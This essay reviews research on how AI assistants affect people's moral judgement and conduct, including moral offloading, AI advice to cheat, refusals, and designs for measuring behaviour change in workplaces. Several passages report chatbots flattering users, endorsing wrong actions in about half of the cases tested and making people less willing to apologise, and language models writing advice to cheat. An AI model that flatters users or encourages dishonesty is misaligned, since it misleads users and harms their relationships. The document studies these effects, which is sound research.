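In real use, some people do hand moral judgements over to chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One category covered people who left judgements about values to the AI. In moderate cases, people regularly asked it to rule on right and wrong, such as whether they were a good person. In severe cases, they did so systematically and might say they trusted only its ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of this.

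The problem was more common in conversations about personal matters. The researchers also looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs and ones where people handed over important personal decisions. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. People who sought moral verdicts usually asked for them outright, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answers.

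Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average, so training AI to please users could make the pattern worse.

The researchers analysed single conversations and did not test what people could do without Claude, so none of this shows that people's judgement deteriorated. They found no clear case of someone adopting a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values, but they could detect this only if the person recognised the conflict in the same conversation. Someone whose judgement had weakened might be the least likely to recognise it.

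Some users regretted handing considerate acts over to Claude. They had sent partners or relatives personal messages that Claude had written or helped to write, and afterwards said things like "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their own values, in this or another way, appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill is not always harmful. Someone who uses GPS can safely forget how to navigate by the stars. In their view, the loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Moral judgement is a skill of this kind.

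### Will the freed effort go to harder cases?

The most hopeful reply is that an AI that handles easy moral questions leaves people more time for difficult ones. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, compares this to how pilots use the autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight but manually handle takeoff and landing, which require the most skill. If AI solved life's easier problems, people might likewise concentrate on the largest ones, such as hunger and healthcare.

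A pilot knows in advance when the plane will land, but a loan officer may discover that a file is difficult only by reading it closely. If the AI treats the file as routine, she may never look at it. New officers also learn on easy files, so they may be unprepared for hard ones if the AI handles the easy ones.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes another difficulty. It makes sense for a decision-maker to turn first to a system that saves her a lot of thought. But if she always hands over the same task first, she will lose the skill that task requires, however well she uses the time saved. The paper suggests that people reflect on how their own abilities may be declining, but says there is no sure way to prevent it.

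People may not get to choose how they use the time AI saves them. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* argues that past automation eventually created new areas for human expertise, but that current technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern. If AI makes reviews faster, a bank could easily give each officer more files.

The experiments offer a little evidence about what people do with the effort they save. Drivers with automatic steering, freed from having to coordinate, drove faster. In the groups with an encouraging robot, teammates encouraged the outsider less but did not encourage each other noticeably more. Both tasks were short and offered few other ways to be considerate, so people with a whole working day might find some. Even so, a bank that wants its officers to spend the time saved on difficult applicants will probably have to assign them that work.

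## Whether a principled AI can raise human standards

Working beside a principled AI could also make the loan officer behave better. Suppose the bank has reached its lending limit for the month, and she is tempted to tell refused applicants that their income was too low because that false reason invites fewer complaints. The AI could advise her to give the true reason, set an example by giving true reasons in its own letters, or object by refusing to write a false letter for her.

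### Advice to be honest

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, used the die-roll task to test how advice affected 1,817 people. They paid one in ten participants £0.50 per reported point. One group received no advice. The other participants first read a short text that encouraged them either to report the true number or to cheat.

People wrote half of the advice texts and could earn a bonus if a reader followed their advice. GPT-J, a language model from 2021, wrote the other half after training on texts by people. Independent coders removed incoherent or unclear texts, so the human and AI advice was of similar quality.

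*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with 1,572 people, which used an older model, GPT-2, and a two-player die-roll task. The first player rolls a die in private and reports a number. The second player sees that number, then does the same. They earn money only if the reported numbers match, from $0.50 each for a pair of ones to $3 each for a pair of sixes. A first player who falsely reports a six therefore gives both players a chance at the top payment, though the second player will usually have to lie too. Only first players received advice, and for them honesty competed with both making money and helping a partner.

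If everyone were honest, the average report in either task would be 3.5. The actual averages, for people who did not know whether a human or an AI had written their advice, were as follows:

| Advice received | One-player task | Two-player task (first players) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 4.22 |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| AI advice to cheat | 4.59 | 4.99 |

Advice from an AI to cheat raised the average report by 15% in one task and 18% in the other, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect in either. Human advice worked the same way. In the one-player task, people reported an average of 3.92 after a human encouraged honesty and 4.58 after a human encouraged cheating.

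The researchers also found that telling participants the source of their advice made no difference. Many policymakers recommend this kind of disclosure in the hope that people will be more wary of a machine's influence. People who knew that an AI was encouraging them to cheat reported an average of 4.61 in the one-player task, almost the same as those who did not know. Without disclosure, people guessed the source correctly only half the time.

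A well-behaved AI would not advise anyone to cheat, so its value as an adviser depends on what advice, if any, the person would otherwise get. These experiments suggest that the loan officer gains nothing from the AI's honest advice if she would otherwise have decided alone. But if she would otherwise have asked a colleague who tells her that everybody fudges refusal letters, asking the AI instead leaves her without that excuse.

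### Why did honest advice fail?

One possible reason is that people were already fairly honest. In the one-player task, the average report without advice was only 0.48 above the honest average. Advice to be honest could therefore lower it by at most 0.48, while advice to cheat could raise it by as much as 2.02.

The experiment also can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI's honest advice ran from a decrease of 0.28 to an increase of 0.31, and a decrease of 0.24 would have halved the cheating.

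The two-player task left more room for improvement, because the average report without advice was 0.72 too high, but honest advice did not lower it. With about 175 people in each group, the results make a decrease of more than about 0.3 unlikely, so the advice probably removed less than half of the cheating. High baseline honesty therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. It is also not typical of such tasks. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that usually 40% to nearly 70% of people are fully honest.

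The AI's advice may also have failed because it was poor. GPT-J has six billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. But human advice failed too, so the model's weakness can't fully explain the result. The format may matter more. Each participant read one general text of at most 100 words, which could not mention numbers or respond to the reader. A current chatbot could ask a person why they want to inflate the number and answer each excuse. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot like this would show whether honest advice fails in general or only when people can easily ignore it.

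Advice to be honest may also fail because people already know that reporting a two as a six is a lie. Advice to cheat gives them a new justification. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who knew the source of their advice rated inflating a report as more justifiable after advice to cheat than after advice to be honest (41 against 28). They also thought it was more common (76 against 67).

When Leib and colleagues adjusted for these and two other ratings, the estimated difference between the two kinds of AI advice shrank by about a third. But participants gave the ratings after reporting their roll, so some may have been using them to excuse what they had just done.

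### Where an AI's advice does have influence

Newer chatbot studies mostly measure moral judgement rather than conduct, and the AI's advice has had more effect on judgement. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT advised people for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and its advice influenced their judgements even when it gave no argument.

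*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* shows that a chatbot can make people's moral judgements stricter. When it argued that an act in a story was worse than the participant thought, the average immorality rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes persisted two weeks later among the 47 of 53 participants who returned. Participants found this chatbot about as likable and convincing as one that discussed the stories without moral arguments, and the researchers conclude that participants did not notice its influence.

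The design has a possible flaw that could account for the change in ratings. When people answer the same question twice, extreme answers tend to move towards the middle, which is also the direction the chatbot pushed. Stories discussed with the neutral chatbot had an average rating of about 5.4, so high and low answers could have moved in opposite directions without changing the average. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The evidence for stricter judgements is also weaker, because only 26 participants had given ratings low enough for the chatbot to push upwards.

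People can judge a stranger more strictly without giving anything up. The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment participants wanted, so even closely related judgements did not reliably change with the ratings. The dilemmas also differ from the die-roll task because people may be unsure of the right answer to a dilemma. This suggests that the AI's advice will help the loan officer decide how to treat an irregular income fairly more than it will help her resist the temptation to write a letter she knows is false. The same influence would be dangerous if the AI's judgement were wrong.

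### Admiration and resentment

A good example can improve people's conduct through moral elevation, the experience of being moved by someone else's goodness and wanting to act well oneself. A loan officer who sees a colleague give up her evening to help a confused applicant complete the forms may feel inspired to do the same.

She may also resent the colleague. People sometimes dislike a do-gooder because the do-gooder makes their own conduct look worse, or because they expect to be looked down on. They can protect their self-respect by deciding that the do-gooder is naive, self-righteous or trying to impress the manager. Someone who resents a good example is unlikely to copy it, and may deliberately do the opposite.

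An AI may provoke less admiration and less resentment. Helping an applicant doesn't take up its evening, so there is less to admire. Karpus and colleagues suggested something similar about machines that cooperate. Resentment seems less likely if people don't feel judged, and the shoppers in Espartel and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios felt less judged by an AI than by an employee. People also suspect AI of fewer ulterior motives, so they would find it harder to dismiss its good conduct as showing off.

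These are inferences from experiments that did not measure admiration or resentment. If they are right, making an AI seem more like a moral agent could strengthen both reactions. An officer who believes the AI cares about applicants may find its patience inspiring, but may also find its objections sanctimonious.

An example can also work without strong emotion, by making a kind of conduct seem normal. Harrell and Traeger's participants cooperated more with a new human partner after playing with a bot that always cooperated than after playing with one that acted at random. People cooperated with Wang and colleagues' fair agents almost as much as with human partners. But these players were also responding to how a partner had treated them. An officer who only watches the AI treat applicants well has no favour to return, and research on moral licensing suggests she might even feel excused from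 making the effort herself.

### An AI teammate in a moral discussion

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI teammate changes how people discuss a moral problem. They asked 217 university students what a self-driving car should do if it could save ten pedestrians only by swerving and sacrificing its passenger. The students could choose to swerve, stay on course or let the car decide at random. They answered alone, discussed the dilemma online for ten minutes in groups of three, and then answered again.

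Thirty-one groups had three human members. The others had two humans and an agent running on GPT-5 that posed as a student. The agent was supportive in 29 groups, showing empathy and seeking consensus, and contrarian in 33, questioning assumptions and raising alternative views.

| Group | Students' claims that included a reason or qualification | Estimated chance that a student changed their choice |
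|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 76% | 17% |
| Two humans and a supportive AI | 86% | 21% |
| Two humans and a contrarian AI | 77% | 30% |

Students gave more reasons and qualifications in groups with the supportive AI than in all-human groups. The differences in how often they changed their choice were too uncertain to be meaningful, and a student's original choice predicted a change much better than group type did. The explanations students wrote afterwards were not reliably more complex in groups with an AI. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI affected the process of moral reasoning more than its outcome.

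This experiment is weak evidence about the effect of an AI's moral example. Only about a quarter of the students with an AI teammate recognised it as an AI, so most thought they were responding to another student. Neither agent was clearly more ethical than the other, and no student had to give anything up. The experiment does suggest that a supportive AI can encourage people to explain their moral views more carefully. That could help a bank, because a manager can check a loan refusal more easily when the officer has explained her reasons.

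### What people learn from a refusal

Refusal is an AI's most forceful form of objection, and it can signal a moral norm. If an officer asks an AI to write that an applicant's income was too low, and it refuses because that isn't true, she may recognise that she has asked for a lie.

The die-roll results cast doubt on how much that signal will achieve. People's reports were related to how common and how justifiable they thought inflated reports were. After accounting for those beliefs, the researchers detected no further link with how appropriate people thought inflated reports were. An officer who already knows that false letters are inappropriate may therefore be little affected by hearing it from the AI. She may be more affected if its reply undermines her excuse, for example by pointing out that the applicant will waste months trying to raise an income that was never the problem.

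A refusal may also have more effect if other people can see it. Leib and colleagues had predicted that people who ignored prosocial advice would be punished more harshly, reasoning that ignoring it makes selfishness look deliberate. If the bank keeps a record of the AI's objections, the officer can't claim she sent a false letter without thinking.

But she can also write the letter herself or use a less scrupulous chatbot, though the extra trouble may discourage some people. The AI's record would look equally good whether or not she did, since it contains only the letters the AI agreed to write.

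A refusal can also teach the officer that whatever the AI doesn't refuse is allowed. Often this is a sensible inference. Suppose that 20% of the requests she has doubts about are wrong, and that the AI refuses 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the acceptable ones. When it complies, the chance that the request was wrong is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%.

Suppose the AI is much worse at recognising one subtle kind of wrong, such as writing a letter that is literally true but misleading, and refuses only 30% of requests for it. If the other figures stay the same, a request of this kind that the AI complies with has a 16% chance of being wrong. An officer who trusts the AI's general record will think the risk is about a sixth of that. She mistakes the AI's compliance for moral approval, when the AI may only have failed to notice a problem.

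Refusing more often doesn't necessarily solve this. With the original figures, a refused request has an 82% chance of being wrong. If the AI still refuses 90% of wrong requests but also 30% of acceptable ones, that chance falls to 43%. Most refused requests are then acceptable, so the officer has good reason to stop taking refusals seriously.

### When a question weakens a norm

An AI can also send the wrong signal before it has decided whether to comply. According to *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), earlier experiments found that a robot can weaken people's moral norms by asking for clarification of an immoral request. It happens in four steps:

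1. A person makes an immoral request that could refer to more than one thing.
2. The robot asks which one the person means.
3. The question implies that the robot is willing to carry out at least one version of the request.
4. The person takes this as a sign that the action is more acceptable than they thought.

For instance, if the officer tells the AI to turn down applicants "from the estate", it might ask whether she means the northern or the southern one. The AI may intend to refuse once she answers, but its question implies that the only issue is which estate she means.

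According to the paper, the problem comes from the order in which robots process language. Dialogue systems typically ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before considering whether the request is permissible. An AI that first considered every possible meaning could refuse immediately if none were permissible.

The effect concerns how people perceive or apply moral norms, and the paper's claim covers only the situations tested, so it doesn't show that a clarifying question would lead a loan officer to discriminate. But the finding complicates the idea that an AI should respond to a vague instruction, such as to maximise profit, by asking what the person means. If the AI asks whether they would prefer honest or inflated reports, it presents cheating as an option, as the profit dial did for Köbis and colleagues' participants.

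### Flattery and honest disagreement

The largest experiments on an AI's disapproval come from research on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how 2,405 people in the United States responded to an AI's verdict on a personal conflict.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel based on a post to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. The differences below are on seven-point scales.

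| Experiment | Participants | How much more "in the right" people felt after flattery | How much less willing they were to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | 1.04 | 0.49 |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, in which 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after flattery. Such messages are closer to conduct than ratings are, though writing an apology for an experiment is easier than delivering one.

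The experiments compared disapproval with flattery and had no neutral group, so the difference could arise entirely because flattery makes people behave worse, rather than because honest disagreement makes them behave better. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement, which makes a neutral comparison difficult. This also supports the worry that people treat an AI's failure to object as approval.

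The comparison still helps someone choosing between a chatbot that flatters and one that disagrees. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, on Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Newer models may do so less often, but a chatbot willing to disagree would have been clearly better than many that people were using.

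Disagreement may work here, when advice to be honest failed with the dice, partly because people in a quarrel often don't realise they are in the wrong. The disapproving replies more often discussed the other person's point of view, which could give participants a new reason to apologise. Saying that they would make amends also cost participants no money.

The effect was smallest for real conflicts, possibly because people resist criticism more when their own pride is at stake. But the real conflicts may also have been less clear-cut than the imagined ones, which other users had already judged. A follow-up could include a group that thinks about the conflict without an AI, and ask everyone a month later whether they apologised.

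People may be less willing to keep using an AI that disagrees with them. Participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that included a warm style or a live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the flattering AI and trusted its integrity 6% to 9% more. Participants often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". So people can believe an AI is principled partly because it often takes their side.

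That belief also affects how much influence the AI has. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The loan officer's trust in a fair AI could make her more receptive to its criticism, but it would also make any flattery from the AI more harmful. If a bank chooses an AI system by asking its staff which one they trust most, it may end up with the one that objects least.

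## How to detect a change in people's conduct in a deployment

Suppose an insurance office adds an AI that reviews its claims handlers' draft decision on each claim and flags any that look unfair, such as a refusal based on an exclusion that doesn't apply. Six months later, the office sends out fewer unfair refusals and gets fewer complaints.

These results don't show whether the handlers have changed. Team output, a person's own contribution and carry-over can move in different directions, so the office has to measure them separately.

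Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) offer a useful model in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study of a tool that reviews clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool gives a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians must acknowledge a red one before they continue. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors who rated a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

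Those figures describe the clinicians and the tool together. To isolate what clinicians did on their own, the researchers counted the visits in which the tool's first signal on any part of the record was red. The tool also logged signals for clinicians without access, who never saw them. Over eleven weeks, the share of such visits fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before it flagged them.

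The tool may not have caused all of the improvement, because Penda also coached these clinicians and told them how they ranked against their peers. The errors were also clinical rather than ethical, but the claims office can use the same method. It should save each handler's draft before showing any flags, and run the AI silently for teams that don't have it yet.

### Five behaviours to track

The office could track five behaviours, each of which is easy to misread.

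| Behaviour | Tempting conclusion | Why it may be wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers raise fewer problems before the AI does | They care less | The AI may be faster, or there may be fewer problems | Have handlers record concerns before any flags appear |
| Handlers rarely override the AI and give a reason | They trust it blindly | The AI may usually be right | Have outsiders judge a sample of accepted and overridden flags |
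| Handlers report more of their own errors | Their work is getting worse | They may be more honest about it | Compare the reports with errors that an audit finds |
| Handlers give vaguer instructions | They want deniability | The AI may already know the details | Judge whether the missing detail could change a decision |
| The AI refuses fewer requests | Handlers ask for fewer improper things | They may have reworded their requests or switched to another chatbot, or an update may have made the AI more permissive | Repeat a fixed set of requests after each update, and survey staff anonymously about other tools |

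Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates why relying on one measure can mislead. New users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The first measure alone suggests that experienced users supervised the agent less, but they may only have supervised it differently.

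Overrides are particularly hard to interpret. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red signal still showing, but the clinician might not have seen or read the warning, or might have disagreed with it, and only disagreement is a real override. The warnings could also be wrong. The independent doctors found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, compared with 20.5% of those that ended with a green one. If the claims office treated every override as a lapse, it would penalise handlers who were right.

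Averages can hide a split among staff. Most of Penda's clinicians left fewer visits in red as the study went on, but those with the highest rates got worse towards the end. The claims office should therefore look at the spread of results across handlers as well as the average.

Someone also has to decide which refusals were unfair. Even with training and worked examples, pairs of Penda's independent doctors agreed only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may disagree at least as much about fairness, so two outsiders should judge each sampled claim without knowing whether the handler had access to the AI.

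The office should also choose its main measure before it sees any data. If it tests five independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. The share of planted problems that handlers report is a good main measure, because the office knows how many there were to find.

### Comparing teams with and without the AI

A baseline from before the AI arrives is essential but not enough. If the AI arrives just before the winter storms, handlers may check less simply because they have more claims. If the office introduces the AI to different teams at different times, it can compare, in the same season, teams that have the AI with teams still waiting for it.

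The office could randomly divide its teams into three groups and follow this schedule:

| Group | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silent | On | Silent | On |
| B | Silent | Silent | On | On |
| C | Silent | Silent | Silent | On |

"Silent" means the AI reviews drafts but handlers see no flags. In the second quarter, comparing group A with the other two shows how handlers behave while they have the AI. In the third quarter, group A has lost the AI and group C has never had it, so a difference between them shows carry-over.

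Two studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, show why group C matters. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a Polish study of doctors who had begun using AI to find polyps, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share that found a precancerous polyp fell from 28.4% before the introduction of AI to 22.1% afterwards.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

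The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a meaningful loss of skill. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. Both studies compared results over time, so a change in patients or working conditions could have hidden an effect or been mistaken for one. A group like C, which works without AI throughout, would help reveal such a change.

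Handlers must know when the flags are off, or they may take the AI's silence as approval. They may also keep expecting colleagues to act as they did while the AI was on, as may have happened with the drivers who lost their automatic steering. Moving some handlers to new teams for the third quarter would help separate the effects of their habits from the effects of their expectations of each other.

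Penda assigned the tool to individual clinicians, so those without it could learn from colleagues who had it. Assigning whole teams limits this but requires more people, because members of a team tend to behave alike.

### Testing whether the AI's good character matters

The staggered schedule measures the effect of having the AI but doesn't show what causes it. To test whether the AI's apparent principles matter, the office needs several equally useful versions of it. A two-by-two design would vary two things independently.

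The office can vary how it describes the AI. Half of the handlers read that its designers built it to be honest and to treat claimants fairly, and the other half read that its designers built it to find errors in claims decisions. Both descriptions must be true, and both should include the same error rate, so that handlers don't assume the AI is more accurate when it is described as honest and fair.

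The other difference is how the AI raises a problem. For half of the handlers in each group, it explains the ethical concern, for example that a refusal would leave a family without heating because of a clause that doesn't apply to them. For the other half, it flags the same draft and cites the same clause but doesn't mention fairness or harm. All handlers therefore get the same help, but only half see the AI raise ethical concerns.

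The mechanisms discussed so far predict different patterns:

| Mechanism | If the office calls the AI principled | If the AI raises ethical concerns | Other evidence for this mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral offloading | Handlers leave it more of the distressing claims | Unclear, since objections could build trust or remove excuses | They keep claims that are tedious but not distressing |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Little change | Little change | Handlers raise fewer problems with any version than without AI, and recover soon after it is off |
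| Complacency | Little change if they know its error rate | Little change | Checking improves once they see what the AI misses |
| Moral licensing | More lapses | More lapses, especially if the office also calls it principled | Lapses occur where the AI doesn't check, as with expenses |
| Exploitation | Handlers give it more messy claims if they expect it always to oblige | Little change unless it objects to being given them | They stop if the AI returns the claims |
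| Crowding out | Little change | Handlers raise fewer concerns themselves | A reminder restores the habit |
| Moral deskilling | Little change at first | Little change at first | Judgement worsens over months, and a reminder doesn't restore it |
| Positive influence | Ethical concerns have more effect | Handlers raise more concerns themselves | The improvement lasts after the AI is off |

These predictions are inferences from the evidence on each mechanism, and some are less certain than others. For example, both changes could worsen diffusion of responsibility if it depends on the AI seeming to have a mind of its own.

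Several mechanisms may also operate at once. Crowding out and positive influence predict opposite responses to the AI's ethical concerns, so their effects could cancel out and leave no average difference. The office could check whether some handlers raised many more concerns than before while others raised many fewer.

The design also shows whether the two changes reinforce each other. Suppose handlers report 76% of planted problems when the AI's flags are purely technical, however the office describes the AI. When the AI raises ethical concerns, they report 78% if the office calls it an error-finder and 86% if the office calls it principled. Calling the AI principled then adds eight percentage points, but only when it raises ethical concerns. This pattern would suggest that people take ethical objections more seriously from an AI they consider principled.

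### Planted test cases

A planted case is a file with a known problem that researchers slip into ordinary work. The claims office could use a closed claim with the personal details changed and a draft refusal that misreads the policy. It would set the AI not to flag the problem, then record whether the handler reports it. The time handlers spend on a file may not show whether they are paying attention, as in the circuit-board inspection experiment.

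Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. The system adds pictures of guns, bombs or knives to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. At the middle of that range, a handler who decides 180 claims in a quarter would see about five planted ones.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores reflect real performance. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners detected planted images more often than real items, so the scores are better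 for comparing groups than for estimating how many real threats get through.

Planted cases have to look genuine. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with planted threats. The screeners judged that about a third had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). A claims office can avoid similar problems by making its planted cases from real files and changing as little as possible.

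The planted cases also have to stay secret. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, describes covert tests at 40 American airports. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than they had when local staff ran them, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Someone outside the claims office should therefore plant the cases and check that every team returns its results. Up to 14% of American airports failed to submit any planted-image data in one year.

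Two additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- Some planted files should contain no problem. Otherwise, a handler who queries everything would appear perfectly careful.
- Some problems should be obvious but troublesome to report, for instance because the handler has to reopen the file and phone the claimant. Others should be subtle but quick to report. A fall on the obvious ones suggests that handlers are less willing to take trouble over claimants, while a fall on the subtle ones suggests that they are paying less attention.

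Some unfairness shows up only when you compare files. Audit studies of discrimination detect it by sending employers or landlords applications that differ only in one characteristic, such as a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity. The claims office could give different handlers copies of the same claim with different names or postcodes, then compare how often they approve each version.

### How many people does the test need?

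Suppose handlers without the AI report 80% of planted problems, and the office wants to know if the AI lowers this to 70%. It uses the usual 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₂ = 0.7 and an average *p* of 0.75, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

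The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The formula gives (1.200 + 0.512)² / 0.01, or about 293.1, which rounds up to 294 cases.

If each handler gets five planted cases, those cases aren't independent, because a careful handler will probably do well on all of them. Suppose the correlation between two cases seen by the same person is 0.2. The office must then multiply the number of cases by

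1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8.

This gives about 529 cases, or 106 people in each group.

Giving each person more cases helps only to a limited extent. Ten cases each would reduce the requirement to 83 people per group, twenty would reduce it to 71, and no number could bring it below 59. A better approach is to also give everyone five planted cases during the baseline and adjust for the results. If the differences in carefulness between handlers are stable over time, about 74 people per group would be enough.

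The correlation of 0.2 may be too high. Buser and colleagues' results imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between two planted images seen by the same screener, which would reduce the number of people needed from 106 to 64. But claims handlers may differ from one another more than licensed screeners, who have all passed the same tests.

Assigning whole teams increases the number of people needed. Suppose each team has ten handlers, and cases seen by different members of the same team have a correlation of only 0.02. The multiplier then rises from 1.8 to 2.7, so each group needs 159 people, or 16 teams.

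The two-by-two design can use the same people to test both changes. With 212 handlers assigned individually, 53 would use each version of the AI. Half of the 212 would see ethical concerns and half would not, which gives the 106 per group needed to test that change. The two descriptions would also have 106 handlers each. But to detect a ten-point difference in the effect of ethical concerns between the two description groups, the office would need about four times as many people, or nearly 850.

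An office with only 40 handlers could not reliably detect a fall much smaller than one from 80% to 55%. It would do better to join a study with other offices than to conclude from its own results that nothing had changed.

### Studying conversations without reading them

Vague instructions and refused requests appear in handlers' conversations with the AI, which managers should not read freely. *Clio* (2024) introduced a system in which AI models summarise conversations and group similar ones, so people can study patterns without reading the conversations. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the system reports only patterns that involve enough different users and does not analyse individuals.

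Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories of answers and their percentages. One group found that people set the direction of the work in nearly three quarters of conversations. A claims office could similarly ask who makes the judgement in difficult claims.

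The question needs careful wording because errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. A question about whether an instruction is vague might group a short, sensible request with an evasive one. The outside researchers first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude. The claims office should instead test its questions on work conversations that some of its handlers have agreed to share.

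Using an AI to classify conversations works better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. The most common severe problem that Sharma and colleagues measured, a serious risk of distorting a person's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, an office with 20,000 conversations a year would have about 15 such cases. If the AI wrongly classified even 1% of the other conversations as severe, it would add about 200 false cases.

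*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows that summaries can still leak private details, and argues for formal privacy guarantees. Claims often include medical and financial information, so a leak could harm claimants as well as staff. The office should remove names before the analysis, restrict access to the results and publish nothing about small groups, since a pattern found in a team of eight could easily identify one person.

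### Objections from staff and claimants

Handlers could reasonably object that planted cases deceive them. The office can reduce the deception by telling them that some files will be tests, without saying which. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that planted images were used to monitor their performance. The error rate that the office gives handlers should include the problems it tells the AI to ignore, and the office should explain the full design when the study ends. It should never fake a complaint or a disciplinary threat.

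Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer wants. An independent ethics committee should approve it, and outside researchers should collect consent without telling managers which employees declined. Careless employees may be more likely to decline, so the researchers should report how many declined in each group.

When the AI runs silently, it may flag an unfair refusal that the handler is about to send. To protect the claimant, someone outside the team should see the flag and correct the decision before the letter goes out. This check could make handlers less careful, but groups A and C would both have it in the third quarter, so it should not distort the comparison between them.

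Surveillance is a more lasting worry, because managers may want to keep using the data after the study. Airports already use planted images to judge individuals, and American screeners who score too low must take remedial training. Five cases are far too few to judge an individual. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for a person. Reliability here is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. With a correlation of 0.2, five cases give a reliability of 0.56, and reaching 0.9 would take 36 cases. At the airport, it would have taken between 357 and 728.

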